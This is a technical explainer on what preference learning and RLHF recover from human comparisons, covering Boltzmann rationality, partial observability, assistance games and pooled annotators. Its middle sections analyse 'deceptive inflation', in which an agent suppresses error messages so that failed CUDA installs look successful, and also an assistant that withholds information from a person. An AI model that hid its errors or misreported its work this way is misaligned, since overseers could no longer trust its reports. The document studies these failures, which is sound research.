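To recover the order of the options, the learner only needs the person to choose the better option in each pair more than half the time. It can then count the choices for each pair and rank the majority winner higher. The ranking will be right whether the curve relating choice probability to reward difference is logistic, normal or irregular, and even if people are more careful about some pairs than others.

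The learner needs the right curve to recover the distances between rewards. In the earlier case, where one answer in 1,000 goes to the worse option, the gap is 6.9 units on the logistic curve and 5.0 on the normal one. Suppose this is the gap between B and C, and A is one unit better than B. The learner must choose between a sure B and a gamble that gives A with probability 0.85 and C with probability 0.15. Relative to B, the gamble's possible gain is worth 0.85 units on average. Its possible loss is worth about 1.04 on the logistic curve, so the learner should refuse the gamble, and 0.75 on the normal curve, so it should accept. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) warns in general terms that a wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the policy.

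A learner can draw some conclusions about the size of the gap between two options without knowing the exact curve that relates gaps to error rates. If the same curve applies to every pair, and a bigger gap always means fewer errors, then equal error rates mean equal gaps, and a lower error rate means a bigger gap. That would be enough for the even gamble in the table, where the learner only has to know which of two gaps is larger.

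If β varies from pair to pair, a learner that assumes it is constant can recover the wrong returns. Suppose trajectories A, B and C have true returns of 3, 2 and 0, and β is 2 for A against B, 0.5 for B against C and 1 for A against C. The person then chooses the better option 88.1%, 73.1% and 95.3% of the time, exactly as someone with returns of 3, 1 and 0 and a constant β of 1 would. The log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to those for A over C, so checking them around a closed loop doesn't reveal the error. The learner ranks the trajectories correctly but underestimates B, so it would choose an even chance of A or C, with an expected return of 1.5, over a certain B, whose true return is 2.

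Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that error rates measure importance. In one of their examples, two responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the second gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as about equally large. Even if the error rates differed slightly, that difference would be a poor measure of the danger of bad medical advice. The error rate depends on how easily people can tell which option is better, and an option can be obviously better without being much better.

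### When a ranking is enough

A system that generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score needs only the correct ranking of those responses, because any increasing transformation of the true reward picks the same one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) make this argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is reasonable here but unnecessary, since an ordinary classifier can also learn the ranking.

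RLHF with KL regularisation needs more, because the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty weight, and then rescales the results to sum to one. Take a reference policy that is equally likely to produce A, B or C, and a penalty weight of 1:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
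| 3, 2, 0 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |

All three sets of rewards rank the options in the same order, but the policy produces B more than twice as often in the first row as in the second. The third row doubles the rewards in the first, and this change in scale alone also changes the result.

The problem gets worse with many prompts. A policy that has to stay near its starting point can't give the best response to every prompt, so training must trade one prompt against another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the most preferred of the available models from data that record only which response won. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another polishes the style of two answers, worth 0.2 each, and wins two comparisons out of three. They also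 followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began, which suggests that such trade-offs are common in practice.

Their theorem doesn't conflict with the recovery argument, because the learner in the theorem doesn't observe error rates. A Boltzmann-rational person who answered each question many times would reveal the gap on every prompt. The added constant could differ between prompts without harm, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. The gaps are comparable across prompts because β is assumed to be the same for all of them. If annotators were more careful with medical questions than with questions of style, the learner would overestimate how much the medical answers matter relative to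 the rest.

### Scale

Comparisons can't separate β from the scale of the returns, because a careful person who cares a little about the outcome can give the same answers as a careless person who cares a lot. Skalse and colleagues take β as given. If β is unknown, the reward functions their results leave possible also include every positive multiple of each one.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best, so a learner that maximises expected return can ignore the scale of the rewards. Scale matters for a KL-regularised learner, as the third row of the table shows. Developers usually handle this by adjusting the penalty weight until the results look right. That also compensates for the unknown β, but only if β is the same for all the choices. Knox and colleagues note that scale also matters when the training loss has terms besides the one for preferences,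 because rescaling the reward then changes the balance between them.

### The number of answers

The proofs assume unlimited data, and learning the distances takes far more data than learning the order. At β = 1, the majority of 25 answers ranks A above B correctly about 99% of the time. To estimate the gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, the learner needs about 500 answers. It needs about 950 for a gap of 2, 2,200 for a gap of 3 and 40,000 for a gap of 6, because it learns the size of a gap mainly from errors, which become rarer as the gap grows. Comparisons with two intermediate trajectories could split the gap of 6 into three gaps of 2, which the learner could measure to the same overall precision with about 8,600 answers in total.

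The learner doesn't have to ask about every pair of items. For a finite set, *ResponseRank* states that the comparison graph must be strongly connected. This means that if every answer is drawn as an arrow from the loser to the winner, there is a path along the arrows from any item to any other. If some group of items never loses to the rest, the best-fitting gap between that group and the rest is infinite.

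Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea to reward models that generalise across items. They note that a ranking stays correct as long as the error in each estimated gap is smaller than the gap itself, so large gaps and well-linked comparisons both help. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on general instruction-following prompts. The model trained on SHP ranked 78% of the test pairs correctly, against 74% for the one trained on HH-RLHF, although the HH-RLHF model had learned larger gaps. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the many safety-related comparisons in HH-RLHF, which are poorly linked to the differences that mattered in the test.

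Datasets for language models usually contain far fewer comparisons than the theory requires. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers, had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models. A typical reward-modelling dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears once. Each pair's observed choice frequency is therefore 0% or 100%, and inverting the model at either value gives an infinite reward gap.

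A reward model can estimate finite gaps from such data by pooling answers across pairs. If it treats a thousand different pairs as similar, their thousand answers can serve as repeated answers to one question. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way comes to predict the choice probabilities accurately as the data grow, provided that the true reward varies smoothly with the numerical features that represent each prompt and response. Recovering the reward therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, as well as on the person's errors. If the network groups pairs with different gaps, more answers of the same kind will not separate them.

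### People who merely learn to choose well

Boltzmann rationality is a demanding assumption, which raises the question of what a learner could recover from someone who simply gets good at choosing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an observer who watches a person repeatedly pick from a set of actions while the person is still discovering what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards.

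One model treats the person as a no-regret learner. Such a learner may earn less reward than they would by taking the best action every time, but the average shortfall per choice goes to zero in the long run. The observer knows only that the person meets this condition, which a great many ways of learning satisfy.

The choices of a person who has no regret reveal little beyond the preferred action. Suppose the person picks the same action every time. That action may be worth 1 and all the others 0, or all the actions may be equally good, and the person has no regret in either case. Whatever method an observer uses to estimate the actions' values, the estimate is wrong by a fixed amount at every step in at least one of these cases, so its total error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Finding a good action is easier, because an observer who copies the person's previous choice does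 almost as well as the person.

An observer can recover the gaps in value between actions if the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula and their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer does this by comparing the logarithms of how often each action occurs. If a person ends up choosing A, B and C with frequencies 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, the logarithms for A and B differ by 1 and those for B and C differ by 2, which are the gaps in value when β = 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method goes to zero if the person learns fast enough and no action becomes too rare.

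The negative result describes the worst case, and an observer who knew how the person explored might learn more from the early mistakes. But a person can learn to choose very well without ever revealing how bad the rejected options are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that knowing only the best action may not help much in practice, because a developer may want a reward function that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment.

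## Proofs that grant the model to an evaluator who sees only part of what happened

A Boltzmann-rational person who watches everything an AI system does gives a learner enough information to find the best policy. Evaluators often see much less. In an early RLHF experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to move between the ball and the camera, and the people judging it mistook this for a grasp. Similarly, an assistant that browses the web may show its user a summary but not the pages it read. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF learns in such cases, keeping the assumption of Boltzmann rationality and changing only what the evaluator sees.

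### What the learner infers

Let s be a trajectory and O(s) the part of it that the evaluator sees, such as a log file. The evaluator knows that the log is incomplete and has beliefs about what lies behind it. B(s | o) is the probability, in the evaluator's mind, that trajectory s produced log o. To the evaluator, a log is worth the expected return under these beliefs:

$$G_B(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

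The evaluator then chooses between two logs by the usual logistic formula, with believed returns in place of true ones. The beliefs can be any probability distribution, even one that is inaccurate or doesn't come from Bayes' rule.

The learner has the full trajectories and assumes that the evaluator saw them too. For a pair s₁ and s₂, it takes the share p of answers for s₁ and inverts the formula:

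$$\hat G(s_1) - \hat G(s_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = G_B(O(s_1)) - G_B(O(s_2))$$

The learner therefore recovers, up to a constant, the return that the evaluator believes each trajectory had, given its log. Lang and colleagues call this quantity G_obs. More data won't help, because the inversion is already exact but recovers the believed return rather than the true one. Two trajectories that leave the same log get the same learned return, even if one succeeded and the other failed disastrously.

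This derivation requires that each trajectory always produces the same log. If logging were random, p would be an average over several possible logs, and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. The derivation also assumes that the learner can assign any return to each trajectory. A reward model that sums rewards over states may be unable to represent G_obs exactly, a complication that Lang and colleagues set aside.

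J(π) is the expected true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) is its expected believed return. Standard RLHF with unlimited data finds a policy that maximises J_obs, not necessarily J. Lang and colleagues argue that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, since it too fits an implicit reward to the evaluator's choices.

### Two ways to look better

The evaluator can be wrong about a trajectory in two directions. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which the believed return falls short, or zero. At most one of them is positive for any trajectory, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaging over the trajectories that a policy produces gives

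$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and a higher believed return.
- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy, and a lower true return.

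The main theorem uses as its reference the policy π* that maximises the true return. If π* does not maximise the believed return, and the policy π̂ found by RLHF does not maximise the true return, then π̂ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts from the assumption that π̂ has a higher believed return and a lower true return than π*, so J_obs − J is larger for π̂. By the equation above, Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ is larger too, so π̂ must have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. A higher Ē⁺ combined with the higher believed return is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ combined with the lower true return is overjustification.

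If every answer is either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0) and the evaluator is always sure of the verdict, Ē⁺ is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and Ē⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. If training raises the approval rate without making more answers right, it must have raised Ē⁺ or lowered Ē⁻.

"Deceptive" here implies nothing about intentions. An agent meets the definition if it stumbles on a misleading behaviour by trial and error and keeps it because it earns approval. Emmons, one of the paper's authors, told Filan in the podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* why they measure errors about reward and compare against the best policy. Without these choices, an agent that doesn't read the phone book aloud might count as deceptive, because its user knows less than they could.

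Overjustification is a stranger idea because it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week and spends the whole hour describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Filan remarked that he rather likes the idea of a robot that works hard to keep him informed, and Emmons agreed that overjustification is more a trade-off between two things people want than a new danger.

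### An agent that hides its errors

In the paper's main example, an agent installs Nvidia drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. The evaluator reads only the log. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA command with error messages discarded, so that the log shows a successful installation but not a failed one. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further r.

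Suppose the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried, failed and hid the failure, for a return of −4 − r. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of h, the silent log is worth 1 − h(5 + r). A log with a visible failure is worth −4. Hiding therefore pays when

$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6. An evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log conceals a failure still prefers it to a visible error message, because there is a 20% chance that nothing went wrong. With r = 0, any doubt that the log conceals a failure is enough for the evaluator to prefer it. Lowering the threshold to 1/4 would require r = 15, three times the penalty for the failure itself.

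The table gives the expected returns for r = 1 in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 0.5. In the second, it installs successfully one time in ten and h is 0.9.

| After the drivers, the agent | True return, first case | Believed return, first case | True return, second case | Believed return, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
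| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them. The evaluator values a silent log at −2 and a visible failure at −4, so at β = 1 they choose the silent log 88.1% of the time. If they saw everything, they would choose the hidden failure only 26.9% of the time, because its true value is −5. The learner infers from the 88.1% that hiding a failure is worth two units. The resulting policy has an overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for the best policy, so this is deceptive inflation. The true loss is half a unit, because the two policies' true values differ only by the evaluator's penalty for concealment.

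A more suspicious evaluator would fix the first case but not the second. In the second, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, because the CUDA installation will probably fail. But if it stops, the log shows nothing about CUDA, and the evaluator assumes that the agent tried to install it and hid the failure. The agent therefore attempts the installation and logs any failure. This behavior, called overjustification, loses 3.5 units.

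When an attempt to install CUDA has a nonzero chance of success below one third, standard RLHF chooses wrongly no matter how suspicious the evaluator is. An attempt with hidden errors leaves either a visible success or the same log as stopping. Such an attempt therefore looks better on average than stopping, whatever the evaluator infers from that log.

### An agent that logs too much

In the second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package of numerical tools. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A verbose setting also logs successes, but the evaluator finds the long output annoying. Suppose stopping after Python is worth 0, a quiet success 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1, and that installing NumPy has a 50% chance of success. If the evaluator believes with probability q that a silent log means a quiet success,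 a silent log has an expected value of 5q.

| After Python, the agent | True return | Believed return, q = 0.9 | Believed return, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| installs NumPy quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| installs NumPy verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator gets an agent that doesn't try to install NumPy, and a sceptical one gets an agent that floods the log. The switch happens at q = 0.3. Neither evaluator gets the best policy, which is to install quietly, because stopping always leaves a silent log, while a quiet attempt leaves an error message if it fails.

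The terms "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification" describe changes in the evaluator's errors, and they don't always match the behaviour their names suggest. In this example, skipping NumPy at q = 0.9 counts as both, even though the agent does nothing to justify itself. The evaluator slightly undervalues the quiet installation when it succeeds but never undervalues stopping, so stopping lowers both the underestimation error and the true return.

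Lang and colleagues ran simulations to check the thresholds. They varied the evaluator's beliefs and the size of the penalty, fitted a reward model to the simulated answers, and computed the best policy for it. The agent's behaviour switched exactly where the algebra predicted in the CUDA example, and with four exceptions in the NumPy example. The learner received exact choice probabilities in tiny environments, so the simulations test the mathematics, not how often the problem occurs in practice.

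### Accurate beliefs

None of this would happen if the evaluator always knew how good the outcome was, as Emmons confirmed to Filan. Being well calibrated, meaning right about how often each possibility occurs, isn't enough. Emmons gave the example of a robot working in a room without a camera. The evaluator may know exactly how often such robots do a good job but can't tell whether this one did, so can't reward it for doing so.

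Lang and colleagues prove that the believed and true returns of a policy are equal if the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly. The evaluator could then give the right value on average without observing anything. But the evaluator would need new beliefs for every new policy, and in RLHF people label trajectories before the final policy exists.

In the first CUDA case, if half the silent logs in the training data conceal failures, an evaluator with h = 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. But training on their answers produces an agent that always hides its errors, so every silent log now conceals a failure. If evaluators notice and raise h to 1, the agent no longer benefits from hiding errors, and silent logs disappear. If their suspicion then fades, the agent benefits from hiding errors again. Filan pointed out that it is hard to find beliefs that match the policy they lead to.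 Emmons replied that evaluators could instead choose their beliefs strategically. In this case they would do better to remain suspicious of silent logs even if a well-behaved agent never produced one.

### A learner that knows what the evaluator believes

Part of the problem is misspecification, since the learner wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Suppose instead that the learner is given what the evaluator saw and the belief B(s | o) for every log. It can then invert the choice probabilities to get the believed value of each log, and look for true returns that would produce those values.

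There may be many. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function fits all the choices exactly when it has the form

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c$$

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. The evaluator's expected value of G′ must be zero for every log, and G′ must be a sum of rewards for separate states. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the return function up to a constant, just as they do with a full view.

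In the CUDA example the ambiguity is dangerous because, unlike potential shaping, it can change the best policy. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and both versions have a true reward of 10. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the evaluator's choices depend only on their average reward, so rewards of 0 for the ordinary success and 20 for the one with suppressed errors would fit the choices just as well. A learner that inferred those values would train the agent to suppress error messages, even with a complete and accurate model of the evaluator's beliefs.

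In the NumPy example, the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from stopping, but other trajectories resolve the ambiguity. The agent can also try NumPy before Python, an attempt that always fails. Comparing that log with an empty one shows that a failure lowers the total reward by 1. Stopping after Python must then be worth 1 more than failing after Python, which leaves a visible error. At q = 0.1, the evaluator's choices put a silent log 1.5 above a visible failure, and so 0.5 above stopping. Since the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of only 0.1, it must be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping. The argument depends on a failure lowering the total reward by the same amount whenever it occurs, which the assumption of additive rewards guarantees.

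Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner in four cases, with r = 1 throughout:

| Case | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, h = 0.5 | hides errors | hides errors | logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, h = 0.9 | tries CUDA, logs errors | stops | stops |
| NumPy, 50% success, q = 0.9 | stops | installs quietly | installs quietly |
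| NumPy, 50% success, q = 0.1 | installs verbosely | installs quietly | installs quietly |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and the learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. The theory explains only two of those successes. In the third, the second CUDA case, the ambiguity remains, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct policy to luck. They also construct an example in which some return functions that fit the evaluator's choices lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

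Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns, but the constant of proportionality can be large. In the last case of the table, a learner that takes q to be 0.2 instead of 0.1 infers that a quiet success is worth 2.5 instead of 5, and goes back to verbose logging. It finds the best policy only if it assumes that q is below 0.125.

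Nobody could write down an evaluator's full set of beliefs for a realistic task, and people don't have opinions about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them. Emmons had a simpler idea, which he had not yet tested. He would ask a language model what a person would believe after seeing a given log, and attach its answer to the trajectory when training the reward model. Language models can already explain that hiding an error message would mislead someone.

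A developer might not need to state the evaluator's beliefs. They could give a pretrained model only what the evaluator saw, then train a small reward predictor on the model's internal representations to match the evaluator's judgements. If those representations resemble the evaluator's guesses about what happened, the predictor could learn the value of the events the evaluator imagined, and the developer could then apply it to full trajectories. This would only work if the model represented imagined and observed events in the same way, and if the training logs covered enough different situations.

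### How much the favourable assumption proves

Filan called Boltzmann rationality a generous assumption in this setting, and Emmons agreed. The proofs grant this assumption and change only how much the evaluator sees. The learner finds the best policy when the evaluator sees everything, but not when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Errors in choosing are therefore not needed to explain the failure. For example, careless labelling can't be blamed for the hidden error messages, because the learner in this model interprets every careless answer correctly.

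The failure also requires much weaker assumptions than the full model. In the CUDA example, hiding errors beats logging them if a silent log looks better than a visible failure, and beats stopping if a visible success looks better than a silent log. The learner only has to rank the three logs correctly, which doesn't require a logistic error curve. The NumPy example does depend on the size of the differences between logs, because the learner has to compare a guaranteed silent log with a gamble.

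In some environments, no pattern of choices by the evaluator would lead the agent to the best action. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, x, y and z. Action z is the best, but it occasionally produces the outcome of x by accident. The evaluator can't distinguish the outcomes of y and z, so the learner has to give them the same value. If that value is higher than the value of x, the agent picks y, which never produces the outcome of x. If it is lower, the agent picks x. The agent never has a reason to prefer z.

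The proofs don't establish that real evaluators do at least as badly as Boltzmann-rational ones. Lang and colleagues say they expect this but don't prove it, and as a general claim it would be false, because one error can cancel another. In the first CUDA case, for example, an evaluator might irrationally dislike short logs and so value a silent one at −5 instead of −2. Hiding errors would then have a believed return of 3, while logging them would still have 3.5, so RLHF would find the best policy. A bias in favor of tidy logs would instead make things worse. Only evidence about actual evaluators can show which biases are more common.

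The favourable assumption supports the paper's negative results much better than its positive ones. If a learner fails with an ideal source of data, it is reasonable to worry about a worse source, but a learner that succeeds with an ideal source may still fail with a real one. In the last NumPy case, a departure from the logistic curve of less than two percentage points would be enough to break the guarantee, because the learner divides a measured gap by 0.1 and so multiplies any error by ten. At β = 1, the evaluator should prefer the silent log to a visible failure 81.8% of the time. If the actual figure were below 80.2%, the learner would value a quiet success at less than 4 and choose verbose logging.

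Emmons told Filan that he also had in mind evaluators who can see everything but can't work out what it means, like a chess player who sees the whole board but can't search as many moves ahead as a computer. One could treat the conclusions that such a person fails to reach as hidden facts, though the paper doesn't develop this idea formally. If it holds up, the evaluator in these proofs is less idealised than the name "Boltzmann-rational" suggests, because they may misunderstand a great deal and only the step from a believed value to a choice has to follow the formula.

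### When the assistant has to live with the errors

Boltzmann rationality isn't always a favourable assumption. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use the formula to model human irrationality, and there the errors themselves cause the problem. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, so their goals don't conflict, but only the person knows what that function is. They asked whether the assistant would ever interfere with what the person sees.

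An action counts as interference if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if the person could reproduce the second by adding noise to the first, but not the reverse. The definition excludes cases in which informing the person takes time or has some other side effect.

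Emmons and colleagues show that if a Boltzmann-rational person makes more errors with complete information, the assistant may suppress some of it to make the decision easier.

Information can make a Boltzmann-rational person choose worse. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between two treatments, the first of which is better by either 1 or 11 units with equal probability. Without further information, the person sees an expected difference of 6 units and picks the worse treatment about 0.25% of the time. If the assistant reveals which case applies, the person chooses wrongly 26.9% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 11, or 13.4% of the time on average. The expected loss rises from about 0.015 to 0.135 units. A perfect chooser would neither gain nor lose from the information, since the first treatment is better in both cases.

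In Lang and colleagues' model of RLHF, the person's errors are only data for the learner and have no direct effect on the world. In the assistance game, the person's choices have consequences, so each error causes a loss that the assistant has an incentive to prevent. Boltzmann rationality helps the learner in RLHF, but in the assistance game it is a defect that the assistant has to work around. Anyone who argues from a favourable assumption therefore has to specify whom it favours.

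Emmons and colleagues don't call this behaviour deception. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, although less certain ones. They contrast their result with experiments in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. In those experiments, the system's objective differed from the person's interests.

They also find two incentives to interfere that don't depend on choice errors. An assistant with private information may suppress an observation to signal to the person, even when the person plays optimally. If the person simply picks whatever has the best immediate result, the assistant may hide something to learn their preferences from the choice they make. That second incentive disappears if the person can tell the assistant their preferences directly.

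## Proofs that grant the model to many evaluators or limited data

In the previous section's proofs, a single Boltzmann-rational evaluator sees only part of the trajectory. Other proofs drop a different assumption and have evaluators who see the whole trajectory. In one group, many people answer, each Boltzmann-rational about their own values, and the developer fits a single reward function to everybody's answers. In another, the answers are as good as the Boltzmann model allows, but the reward model still has a small average error when training stops.

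### A majority that cares less

Suppose β = 1 and people compare two responses, A and B. For 60% of people, A is worth 3 units more than B. For the other 40%, B is worth 6 units more than A. On average B is better, by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6 units. But the majority choose A 95.3% of the time and the minority choose it 0.2% of the time, so A's share of all the answers is

$$0.6 \times 0.953 + 0.4 \times 0.002 \approx 0.573$$

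A developer who assumes there is only one evaluator will invert the formula, infer that A is better by 0.29 units, and train the policy to prefer A.

Everybody in this example chooses exactly as the model says. The problem arises because the logistic curve flattens. A gap of 3 units moves a person's choice probability 45 percentage points away from an even split, and a gap of 6 units moves it just under 50 points. So although people in the minority care twice as much, each has only slightly more influence on the result.

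Collecting more anonymous answers doesn't help, because different populations can produce the same win rate. If everyone valued A 0.29 units more than B, A would also win 57.3% of the comparisons, but in that population A would be the better option. Halpern and colleagues point out that such pairs of populations exist for any choice curve that isn't a straight line.

If the developer knew who gave each answer and could ask everyone many times, they could recover the gaps of 3 and −6 and average them. The failure therefore comes from pooling the answers, not from people's errors. Even a second answer from each person would help. If each person's errors are independent, 54% of people in the divided population would choose A twice, compared with 33% in the united one. Halpern and colleagues describe several proofs that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person or one choice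 of the best of three responses can identify the mix of values.

### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of winning against the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for the standard loss and any mix of people behind the answers. The proof assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a reward model that can give each response any reward.

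The proof is short in the version that Halpern and colleagues give. When the loss is at its minimum, a slight change in one response's reward r(a) has no effect on the loss. This happens only if the fitted model predicts the right average win rate for that response:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and both sums count a response's comparison with itself as ½. The left side rises with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo found this identity in 1929 while working out how to rank players in a tournament.

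With one Boltzmann-rational evaluator, the response with the higher value also has the higher Borda count, so the theorem is harmless. With a mixed population the two rankings can come apart. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader who compare summaries, each choosing by the logistic formula with β = 1:

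| Summary | Value to type 1 | Value to type 2 | Value to type 3 | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but gets the highest reward. Although the margin is tiny, a policy trained without a KL penalty would produce only medium summaries.

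The ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. In another of their examples, two equally common types of evaluator assign values of 6 and 3 to the first response, 1 and 9 to the second, and 4 and 4 to the third. The second response has the best average and narrowly beats the first head to head. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it 52% of the time. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the second gets the highest reward, but when it makes up 4%, the first does. A single Boltzmann-rational evaluator wouldn't cause this problem, because one set of rewards would fit all the comparisons.

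Something like the red-bus problem therefore returns, even though people compare only two responses at a time. Adding paraphrases of one response changes what the other responses are compared against, which can change their rewards when evaluators have different preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this by Procaccia and colleagues, along with a fix that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. To use it, the developer must decide which responses count as close.

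Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in opinion surveys. One, by the Pew Research Center, asked 5,101 people in the United States how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues estimated values for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the answers. The Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although no group did, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. A moderate change in how often each option served as an opponent changed the Borda winner. They used a Boltzmann-type formula to estimate the values, so the exercise shows that realistic divisions of opinion are enough to cause the problem if the model holds.

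### When pooling does no harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received. They prove that pooling still ranks responses by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The hidden context in the 60/40 example doesn't add this kind of noise, because people disagree about A and B themselves.

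Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The few who need the grant care about it a lot, but RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. The researchers also construct a case that tyranny of the majority can't explain, in which the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair but the fitted rewards still get the order wrong. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons.

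Whether average value is the right target is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving strong preferences less weight hurts the low-income students, but catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The Borda theorem doesn't require Boltzmann rationality. It holds for any fixed choice probabilities, and in Siththaranjan and colleagues' formal model, people make no errors once the hidden context is given. The theorem describes what the loss function does to a set of win rates. Shirali and colleagues assume that each individual follows the Boltzmann model, and they show that well-behaved individual errors don't correct the result.

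Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was more harmless. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on the helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. They then trained a model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of one score, and judged responses by the low end of that distribution. This reduced the figure to 13.4% and lowered accuracy on the helpfulness test from 68.2% to 66.2%. These results are for reward models, and a chatbot trained on them might behave differently.

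Real reward models also can't assign an arbitrary reward to each response, because they have to generalise. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues for reward models that add up weighted features of a response. Such a model can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons. The annotators in that proof make no errors, so the result doesn't depend on Boltzmann rationality either.

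### How much value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average value a method can lose, since choosing the wrong response matters little if it is almost as good. They put each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that everyone chooses by the logistic formula with the same β. The distortion of a method is the average value of the best policy divided by the average value of the policy the method finds, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the average value that the best policy would give them.

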